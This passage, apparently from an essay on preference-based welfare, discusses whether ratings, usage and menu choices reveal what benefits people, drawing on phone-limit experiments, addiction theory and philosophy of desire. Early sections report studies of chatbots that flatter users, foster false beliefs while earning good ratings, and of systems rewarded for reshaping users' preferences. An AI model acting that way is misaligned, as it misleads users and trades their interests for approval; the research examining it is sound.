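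A preference theorist can also point out that many participants didn't know what they were choosing. Participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective about as often as they did the critical one. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed general descriptions of ideal AI behaviour by 1,500 people in 75 countries, truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, although people meant different things by it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that ratings given in the moment work against this wish, because people reward the answer that feels right. One possible repair is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan think this helps only partly, because people's existing beliefs also shape their answers to the hypothetical question.

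Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, that she would hand her moral judgements over to the AI, and that the AI would take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect her values, such as writing a break-up message. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300.

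Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the transcript showed that the harm had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average.

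Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that people notice. Someone who immediately regrets sending an AI-written message can come back and complain, whereas a user whom the assistant has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him is grateful for the help. However, the low ratings are partly a result of the study's method, because the researchers often identified actions against a person's values by looking for expressions of regret. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a better answer. Some people may like to defer to an adviser, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so a thumbs-up for a ready-made message may not be a mistake.

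A further test suggests that training on ratings doesn't have to make these behaviours more common. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests designed to elicit them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answer that a preference model scored highest. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The picked answers showed the behaviours about as often as randomly chosen ones would have. That is less often than users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but picking answers this way didn't reduce the behaviours either.

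Unlike those two studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed people over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

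The researchers didn't randomise time spent, so people may have used the chatbot more because they were getting lonelier, rather than choosing something that isolated them. On average, loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. The engaging voice gives some evidence that an assistant can be more appealing without being worse for people. People used it the most, for 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet for a given amount of use they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages faded among heavy users.

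### Russell's uncertain machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a more careful way to use preferences. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what they are and treat everything people do as evidence about them. A thumbs-up would then be one piece of evidence among many, and the machine would have a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because the person may have information about her preferences that the machine lacks.

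Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% probability that Nora wants reassurance about her novel and a 50% probability that she wants frank advice. It praises a chapter, and she gives it a thumbs-up. If 90% of people who want reassurance do that, and 60% of people who want frankness do too because praise is pleasant either way, the probability that she wants reassurance rises to only 60%. Later she asks for the criticisms a hostile reviewer would make. If 10% of people who want reassurance do that, compared with 40% of people who want frankness, the probability falls to 27%, and the assistant should stop praising her work so effusively.

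This improves on adding up thumbs ratings and is still based on preferences. But its conclusions depend on the assumed link between behaviour and preference. If the designer had assumed that only 10% of people who want frankness would applaud praise, the same two actions would leave a 69% probability that Nora wants reassurance. Her behaviour can't show which assumption is right, because the assistant needs the assumption to interpret her behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same difficulty in interpreting how users respond to reminders and autoplay.

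### When the assistant changes what people want

The calculation also assumes that Nora's preference doesn't change while the assistant works it out. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), including Russell, drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model people whose preferences can change as they interact with a system, and show that training which treats preferences as fixed can reward the system for changing those preferences.

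Nora can illustrate this too. Say that at first she values a frank conversation at 6 and a flattering one at 2. After two flattering conversations she gets used to praise, and from then on values each flattering conversation at 9. If the assistant is always frank, her preferences don't change. The totals over ten conversations depend on which preferences do the scoring:

| Scored by | Always frank | Always flattering |
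|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the time of each conversation | 60 | 76 |
| Her original preferences | 60 | 20 |
| Her preferences at the end | 60 | 90 |

Over only the first two conversations, frankness scores higher, 12 to 4. This complicates OpenAI's diagnosis that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A system trained to maximize only the next rating may flatter people who already enjoy it, but one trained to maximize ratings over months has more to gain from getting people to enjoy flattery. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a shorter planning horizon as a partial protection against unwanted influence.

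Judging the assistant by Nora's original preferences would solve this case, but it would also count against an assistant that taught her to love difficult poetry. A stricter rule allows influence only when it is an improvement by both the old preferences and the new ones. That rules out the flattery, but it would also stop an assistant from talking a man out of a conspiracy theory for as long as he is attached to it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and conclude that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. They leave open which preferences should take priority.

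Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would judge the change itself by asking, among other things, whether the person endorses it on reflection, whether it rests on accurate beliefs and whether anyone manipulated her. Endorsement is the only one of these tests that a preference theorist can run by consulting the person alone. It would have missed much of what Sharma and colleagues found, because most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still believed them and expressed no regret.

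## People who pay to limit their own phone use

A person can judge her own behaviour in advance as well as afterwards. At breakfast, when she isn't looking at the feed, she might say that she would rather not have the app on her phone tonight. Economists call this a menu preference, a preference between sets of options, such as a phone with the app and a phone without it. If she would pay to have the app blocked, but scrolls for an hour whenever it isn't, her usage log records the scrolling but not her preference for blocking the app. So the preference theorist's most direct reply to the scrolling example is to collect more preferences.

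### When a smaller menu is better

In standard economic theory, an extra option can't make a person worse off. A person judges a menu by the best thing on it, so someone who prefers a book to a feed should be indifferent between the menu {book} and the menu {book, feed}. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from people who aren't indifferent. Their example is someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by noon, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant in the morning. Likewise, someone who strictly prefers {book} to {book, feed} reveals that the feed tempts her. Gul and Pesendorfer later argued that economics needs only choices, and their theory fits that view because its evidence of temptation is a person's choice of menu.

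They give the value of a menu A as:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how much she values each option when she can commit to it in advance, and v is how tempting each option is when she chooses. She picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between her plan and her urges. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting option on the menu. If she picked that option, its v cancels out and she is left with its u. If she picked another, she gets its u minus the difference between the two v's, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

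Suppose that Dan, who regrets his evenings on the app, values the book at 6 in advance and the feed at 3. The feed has a temptation of 5 for him, and the book has none. Ruth, who is glad of her time on the app, values the feed at 6 and the book at 3, and neither tempts her. A third user, Priya, has the same values as Dan, but the feed has a temptation of only 2 for her.

| | Dan | Priya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
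| Value of {book} | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Value of {feed} | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Picks from {book, feed} | feed (8 against 6) | book (6 against 5) | feed (6 against 3) |
| Value of {book, feed} | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Effect of blocking the feed | +3 | +2 | −3 |

Dan and Ruth both choose the feed when they have it, but blocking it helps Dan and hurts Ruth, so he would pay to block it and she would pay to keep it. Their rankings therefore differ once they cover menus (the sets of options available), and the critics' premise that compulsive and valued behaviour can share a ranking fails in this case. Priya never opens the app, so someone reading a log of her use would think she had no interest in it. Yet she would pay to be rid of it, because reading with the feed in reach takes effort.

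Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences over menus fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Three adapt the usual axioms for choices among gambles. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this could fail if temptation builds up as options are added. Someone might cope with either Instagram or YouTube on her phone but lose whole evenings when she has both. She would then rank a phone with both apps below a phone with either one alone. The formula also implies that once Dan gives in, a stronger craving does him no further harm, which is hard to believe of a serious addiction. The theory probably suits ordinary temptation better than the worst compulsion.

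### An experiment with screen-time limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, offered real phone users a choice of this kind. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and ran the experiment from March to July 2020. The results cover the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and at the start this total averaged 153 minutes a day. 42% thought they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody thought they used them too little. Those who said "too much" wanted to cut down by 34% on average.

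The researchers let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When participants reached a limit, some could override it at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. A survey walked them through setting limits, which were optional. At some point 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group offered limits spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than the group without them, a reduction of 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone.

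The researchers also asked people with limits to choose between keeping them for another three weeks and giving them up for various sums. A few randomly selected participants got what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people passed up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% passed up at least some money, and 20% passed up more than $10. A consumer in the standard economic model would take the money, since she can stop scrolling whenever she likes.

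A second treatment, assigned independently of the first, paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So people use these apps partly out of habit, though habits can also be good, such as practising the piano every day.

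Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments to estimate how much use came from self-control problems. In their model, temptation makes each hour on the apps seem worth some extra amount of money at the time, an amount that the user leaves out when planning ahead. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour cuts it by about 22 minutes.
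2. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes. If they removed all temptation, then temptation has the same effect on use as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour.
3. A lasting cut also weakens the habit. Each minute cut removes about another half a minute, which removes another quarter, and so on, until 24 minutes has become about 48.
4. Since 48 minutes is 31% of the original 153, self-control problems account for 31% of use.

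The experiment measured the 16%, but the 31% is a forecast. If habits weakened as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, the limits probably didn't remove all temptation, since many people could override them. Most of the alternative estimates were also higher than 31%. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the guided setup probably led more of them to use the limits. Before the study, only 5% used any app to limit their phone use.

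The averages also hide large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to what people gave up to keep the limits, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. By comparison, it cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. If these figures are roughly right, many people use social media too much by their own standards and still gain from having it.

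Allcott and colleagues would apply the same test to the design of apps. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. The distinction now matters legally, because in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. But researchers have done little work so far on which features are addictive and which are merely engaging.

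### People who don't expect to be tempted

A limit is worth paying for only if you expect to need it. Suppose Dan sincerely believes every morning that he will read his book that night. He is then indifferent between the menus {book} and {book, feed}, so he pays nothing to block the feed, and he scrolls until midnight. His preferences between the two menus look the same as those of a man who does read his book.

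To test how well people predict their own use, Allcott and colleagues reminded participants how much they had used the six apps over the previous three weeks, asked them to predict the next three, and offered $1 or $5 for a prediction within 15 minutes a day of their actual use. People without limits or payments underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In the model, this means they failed to foresee about a quarter of the temptation they would face. So most people in this sample knew roughly how much they would use the apps, although a small average error could hide a few people who were badly wrong.

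Predictions are beliefs, so the economist has now gone beyond preferences, but that seems a small concession. The larger problem is that people misjudge their time for many reasons. Someone who stays up with a good novel also reads for longer than she planned, and she may be glad she did. Underestimating indicates a self-control problem only if the person would have wanted to stop, which is what the economist was trying to find out.

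People may also fail to act on what they know. Participants who were due to receive the payments correctly predicted that cutting down would make it easier to use the apps less later. This gave them a reason to start before the payments did, but their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. An economist who looked only at their behaviour in those weeks would conclude that they did not know the apps were habit-forming.

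In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues accept that limits work best for people who know they have a problem and want to address it. For adults who don't, they suggest teaching them how apps hold their attention, prompting them regularly to consider limits, and perhaps setting default limits that they can change or turn off. They are less hopeful about teenagers, who may not have well-formed long-run preferences about how much social media is good for them. Asking more questions won't uncover a settled view if a teenager doesn't have one. They therefore turn to parental controls and school rules, which rely on what adults think is good for teenagers. That seems sensible, but it departs from judging people's lives by their own preferences.

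### Four weeks without Facebook

A user may also misjudge what life without an app would be like. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement of the same size as the one from the screen-time payments.

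Economists often value a free service by the least money people would accept to give it up, which they call willingness to accept. After the experiment, the people who had been off Facebook valued it less and used it much less than they otherwise would have. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits people.

Which price is right depends on how the break affected people. If it taught them that they could manage well without Facebook, the later price is better informed, and a preference theorist has good reason to use it. But the break may instead have changed what they wanted. Someone who doesn't see an old friend for a month may miss her less by the end of it, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they had overvalued the friendship. The improvement in well-being favours the first explanation, but it is small, and anyone who relies on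 it is using people's reports of how they feel to decide which of their preferences to trust.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Another weakness of willingness to accept is that it normally measures what one person would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays.

Suppose a student uses an app because all her friends do, and being on it with them is worth $20 a month to her. If she left on her own, she would miss invitations and jokes, and her life would be $30 a month worse than if she had neither the app nor this problem. If the app didn't exist, her friends would make plans in other ways, which would be worth $25 a month to her. She would therefore need $50 to leave alone, but would pay $5 for the app to disappear for everyone. The standard measure counts that $50 as the app's benefit, but $30 of it is the cost of being left out, which she would face only because her friends use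 the app.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where the answers had real consequences. The standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, found that students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the estimated benefit became negative. On average, students would have to be paid to leave alone, but would pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that more than 1,000 students took part, and call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

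The verdict changes because the options are different. A student deciding whether to open Instagram is choosing between being on it and being the only one off it. She never gets to choose whether Instagram exists, so even a perfect record of her behaviour wouldn't reveal her preference about that. Offering her a screen-time limit wouldn't reveal it either. She would turn the limit down because she would be the one left out, and an economist who took her refusal as a sign that she was happy with the app would be mistaken.

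Edelman and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide which comparisons to ask about. The collective trap is a good example, because researchers had to think of the missing option. But they needed only to suspect that people were on the platforms because other people were, which doesn't require a thick concept of friendship. The students' preferences were then enough to support a more critical verdict on social media than their behaviour would have supported.

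Some people have found ways to limit phone use as a group, an option they don't have when each person chooses alone. In a policy brief, Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Allcott and colleagues also point out that social traps and temptation may make each other worse, since one person's overuse makes the app harder for her friends to leave.

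The findings come from college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than most people's do. The negative estimate is also an average. Some students presumably love Instagram, and closing it would harm them while relieving the others. Adding up what each side would pay is one way to compare the gains and losses, but we can't conclude from the students' preferences that it is the fair way.

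### Wanting to be kept from something good

People can want to be kept from things that are good for them, so Dan's wish to have the feed blocked does not by itself show that the feed is bad for him. Suppose a man is in a loving relationship with another man, and his family has taught him that this is shameful. Every Sunday he resolves to spend the week alone, but he always ends up going to see his partner. He would pay for an app that blocked his partner's number. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, an evening alone has a u of 6, an evening together has a u of 3, and the temptation to go is 5. These numbers are the same as Dan's, so the formula again implies that removing the option of an evening together leaves him better off by 3.

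Gul and Pesendorfer explain why they favor u. In their theory, a person ranks the options by u in both the morning and the evening. Temptation is a burden he would like to avoid, so he is "unambiguously better off" without it. They contrast this with an older approach, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, where the morning self and the evening self want different things. In Strotz's model, taking away an option is never a clear improvement, because the evening self loses by it.

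They also point out that the two models predict the same behaviour for people who always give in. So an economist could observe every choice Dan makes, including his choices between menus, and still have two theories that fit equally well but differ on whether blocking the feed makes him better off. Bénabou and Pycia show in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that even Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can describe a costly struggle between a Planner and a Doer. The formula is the same whether the struggle is over a phone, where it is natural to back the Planner, or over the ashamed man's partner, where most of us would back the Doer.

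An economist might reply that we should look at what happens once the limit is in place, as Allcott and colleagues did. People with limits or payments were less likely to say that they lost sleep over their phones or used them longer than they had intended. Across all the survey measures combined, the benefits were two to three times as large for people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down. If the ashamed man blocked his partner's number and became miserable, a survey would probably detect this. The reply is good in many cases, but it uses well-being to check preferences, and it may be less reliable over a few weeks, when the man could feel mostly relief. Even in the phone experiment, neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

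The price people accept for giving up an activity might also help distinguish compulsion from connection. Participants gave up 39% of their time on the apps for $2.50 an hour, even with the apps there to tempt them, so much of that time can't have meant a great deal to them. Few people would sell their evenings with someone they love at that rate. A low price therefore suggests that little is at stake, but a high one could come from love or from craving, since an alcoholic wouldn't sell his evening drinks cheaply either.

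The economist could also ask the man again far from his family, which is a step towards asking what he would prefer under better conditions. His answer might well change. Dan's answer would probably change too if someone asked him at eleven at night with the feed open, but nobody proposes using that answer. The economist needs a view about shame and scrolling, beyond what either man's menu preferences show, to treat the family as a distorting influence on the man's plans and the feed as one on Dan's evenings.

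Economists can avoid much of this by offering tools that people are free to ignore. In ongoing work, Allcott and colleagues are comparing limits that users can override immediately with limits that make them wait. If temptation fades within minutes, a short wait brings Dan's choice closer to the one he would have made that morning, and he can still open the app when he has a good reason. The wait would also do little harm to the man who wants to ring his partner. Economists can offer the tool without deciding which side of either man is right. The estimates of 31% and $20 billion do depend on that decision, because they are based on the assumption that what people would have chosen in advance was what was good for them.

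## The willing and the unwilling addict

An economist who backs Dan's morning plan against his evening scrolling needs a reason to treat the plan as more truly his. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered one in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will*, next to his own criticism of it. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A man can want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move him to smoke.

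Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same physical dependence and take the same drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that he took it against his will, even though he did something he wanted to do. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, and may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons too. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to bring it back.

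Dan is a mild version of the unwilling addict. Ruth probably isn't an addict, since she could stop if she had a reason to. But there could be a third user, Leo, who couldn't put the app down if he tried and has never wanted to try. His scrolling is both compulsive and valued, which blurs the contrast between the two. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether it expresses who they are. A company would group Leo with Dan if it tested whether users can stop when a reminder appears, but with Ruth if it asked whether they stand behind the time they spend.

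Regret doesn't make someone an unwilling addict either. The Cosmos Institute essay *What You Want To Want* applies Frankfurt's distinction to phones. It argues that people who regret their screen time may only be choosing between several good things, and that most can regain control by deleting an app or changing a setting. It accepts that a minority may not be able to.

### The addict as a careful planner

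Frankfurt assumes that the unwilling addict is divided against himself. Two economists argued that an addict's behaviour needs no such explanation. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, model him as someone with stable preferences who foresees the consequences of what he takes and plans his whole life accordingly. His enjoyment at any moment is

u(y, c, S), where S changes at the rate c − δS

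Here c is how much of the addictive good he consumes, y is everything else, and S is a stock that his past use has built up. Using the good adds to the stock, which fades at a rate δ. He weighs the shop price of a cigarette together with any later loss of health, earnings and enjoyment from smoking it, and he discounts the future at a rate σ.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if using more of it now leads him to use more later. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more appealing, but it also makes further additions to the stock more harmful. In their model he is potentially addicted when

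(σ + 2δ) × (how much the stock adds to the appeal of the next cigarette) > (how fast the harm from adding to the stock grows)

Jogging and religion can also be addictive by this definition. An addiction is harmful if the stock of past consumption lowers a person's later enjoyment and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. People who care less about the future are more easily addicted to harmful things.

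A strong addiction can have a tipping point. Suppose a smoker's stock loses a fifth of its size each year, and his best plan is always to smoke 0.3 times his stock, minus 2. With a stock of 20, he smokes 4 units and loses 4, so his stock stays the same. With a stock of 22, he smokes 4.6 and loses 4.4, so his habit grows. With a stock of 18, he smokes 3.4 and loses 3.6, so he drifts towards giving up. A bad year that pushed him from 18 to 22 could leave him a smoker long after the trouble had passed. Becker and Murphy suggest that peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam had lasting effects of this kind.

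Economists can test several of the model's predictions. If the government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, smokers should cut down now, because smoking now strengthens a habit that will soon be more expensive. A permanent price rise should reduce smoking more than a temporary one, and its effect should grow over time. Strong addictions should end abruptly, because when one cigarette makes the next more rewarding, a smoker who has decided to stop has little reason to cut down gradually.

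Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States fell by 34% in the 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, which suggests that many smokers cared about distant harm. The evidence on prices was weaker. A later paper, *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that the results of earlier studies were very fragile. It ran a new test using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet brought into force, and found that smoking fell before the taxes took effect.

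So smokers do look ahead to some extent. But an unwilling addict who knows he'll crave cigarettes next year at the higher price also has a reason to cut down now. The evidence from phones fits Becker and Murphy's theory less well. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who knew they would later be paid to use their phones less cut down very little beforehand, and many gave up money to keep their time limits. Becker and Murphy's addict would never pay for a limit, because he already carries out the plan he thinks best.

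Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both will make the change once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term losses. On this view, Dan's annoyance at midnight is a wish that stopping were easier. The theory still allows for a difference between him and Ruth, since her past evenings strengthen her friendships and his might only make him restless. But it implies that both are doing the best they can. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, perhaps because a death or a divorce started the habit, and say they would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. That may be true of some people who drink after a bereavement, but it is a poor description of someone who pays to have the bottle locked away.

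### Preferences about preferences

If addicts have conflicting wants, a preference theorist can try to record the conflict. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did this in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), using the example of a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Sen's *Rational Fools* similarly proposes ranking whole preference rankings, which allows for a person who acts on one ranking but thinks another is better.

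Using ≻ for "is preferred to", Dan and Ruth look the same at the first level, since for both of them

90 minutes ≻ 30 minutes

At the second level they differ:

- Dan: (30 ≻ 90) ≻ (90 ≻ 30)
- Ruth: (90 ≻ 30) ≻ (30 ≻ 90)

This is a success for preference theory, because it separates the two users by their own preferences. But a survey would have to word the question carefully, because Frankfurt notes that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For instance, a man might be curious what it is like to crave heroin and have no wish to take any.

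The two levels still leave out Dan's reasons. He might want to prefer his book because he loves novels, or because a colleague sneered at him for being on his phone. Frankfurt accepts this in a footnote, where he says that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. The original complaint against rankings therefore applies to second-order preferences too.

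Watson also asks why a higher-order desire should have any special authority. It is one more desire, and a person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Dan might also have a third-order desire. Perhaps he wishes he were less earnest and didn't worry about how he spends his evenings. That would count in favor of scrolling, and a fourth-order desire could count in favor of the book again. Frankfurt replies that the series can end without being arbitrary if a person commits himself decisively to one of his desires, because he has then decided that there are no further questions to ask. Watson answers that if the commitment settles the matter, the orders of desire don't, and Frankfurt still has to explain what is special about committing oneself.

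Watson's own explanation is that people value some things and merely want others. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing it and doesn't weigh it against the disadvantages. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles he would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. People also usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which desire should win. Dan wants his desire to read to prevail because he thinks an evening with the book would be better.

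Hausman's definition of a preference, as a comparison that takes in everything that matters to the person, could account for much of this. Dan's judgement that the book is better would then be his preference, and what he does at eleven at night would be a failure to act on it. A theory built on such preferences can easily accommodate the unwilling addict. But it assumes that Dan has weighed his reasons, and an observer can no longer infer his preferences from his behaviour.

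### Better-informed preferences

Other theorists ask what people would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi counted a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for making choices. The philosopher Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated and vivid reminders of the relevant facts. Peter Railton, another philosopher, asked what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want.

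A fully informed Dan would already know what was in every post, so he would have no use for the feed, and neither would a fully informed Ruth. Railton's version avoids this odd result because it relies on what each of them would advise their ordinary self, who hasn't seen the posts, to do. Dan's adviser would know how each evening was going to turn out and how Dan would feel about it the next day, and would probably recommend half an hour on the app and then the book. Ruth's adviser would probably tell her to carry on. These seem to be the right answers, but nobody can ask the advisers, so a platform would have to guess their advice from evidence such as surveys and trial breaks.

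The philosopher David Sobel doubts that anyone could be as fully informed as these theories require. To compare two lives, a person has to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences are open only to people who haven't had certain others. Someone who has been online since she was twelve can't find out what friendship is like for a person who has never seen a phone. If she tried out the lives in turn, her memory of one would affect how she experienced the next. If she forgot each life before starting another, she would never know them all at once. This is a serious problem for theories that rank whole lives, but a minor one for Dan, who has spent many evenings scrolling and some reading, and can remember both.

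### Setting suspect choices aside

Economists who distrust all these reconstructions can rely more directly on what people choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that, roughly, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. When her choices between x and y conflict, the rule doesn't rank them. They show that under weak assumptions the rule's rankings are never circular, and that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

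Choices can conflict because of what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner wouldn't treat as part of what she gets, such as the time at which she decides or which option is the default. An analyst may also remove some choices from consideration before applying the rule. Suppose Dan and Ruth each decide how long to spend on the app tonight, once at breakfast and once with the feed open:

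| | Dan | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at breakfast | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Choice with the feed open | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Verdict if both choices count | none | 90 is better |
| Verdict if only breakfast counts | 30 is better | 90 is better |
| Verdict if only the evening counts | 90 is better | 90 is better |

If the analyst counts both the breakfast and evening choices, the rule distinguishes Dan from Ruth without requiring a decision about which of his choices is authentic. It supports Ruth's use of the app and is inconclusive about Dan's. This would be useful to a company that wanted to know which users to worry about. To conclude that Dan should spend less time on the app, the analyst has to discard his evening choice. If the analyst discards his breakfast choice instead, the two users look alike again.

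Bernheim and Rangel note that in this kind of case, some people trust the earlier choice because the person isn't yet feeling the urge, while others trust the later one because he fully appreciates the reward only then. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write, and they keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

Even an analyst who discards nothing has to say which features of a situation are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by Dan at eleven at night" wouldn't be true if his wife chose for him, so the timing belongs to the act of choosing and is ancillary. They acknowledge that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. The test is fairly neutral because it doesn't depend on any view about how Dan should spend his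 evenings.

Psychology might give a reason to discard the evening choice. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, an earlier working paper by Bernheim and Rangel (2002), bases a theory of addiction on the premise that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. If a buzzing phone makes Dan reach for it regardless of what he wants, his reaching is weak evidence of what he wants. But cues also prompt behaviour that people are glad of. The smell of dinner brings a family to the table, and nobody would discard their decision to eat together because a cue prompted it.

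### Where the standards come from

The critics mainly object that all these corrections depend on values from outside the preferences. Edelman and colleagues ask what counts as full information and which conditions count as ancillary. They argue that an analyst can't settle either question from preferences, and so has to rely on judgements about flourishing and authenticity. They add that the corrections can only exclude obviously distorted preferences. An analyst who discards Dan's evening choice still doesn't know what he values about the book.

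*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reaches a related conclusion from experiments. In one, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers picked a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. This inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

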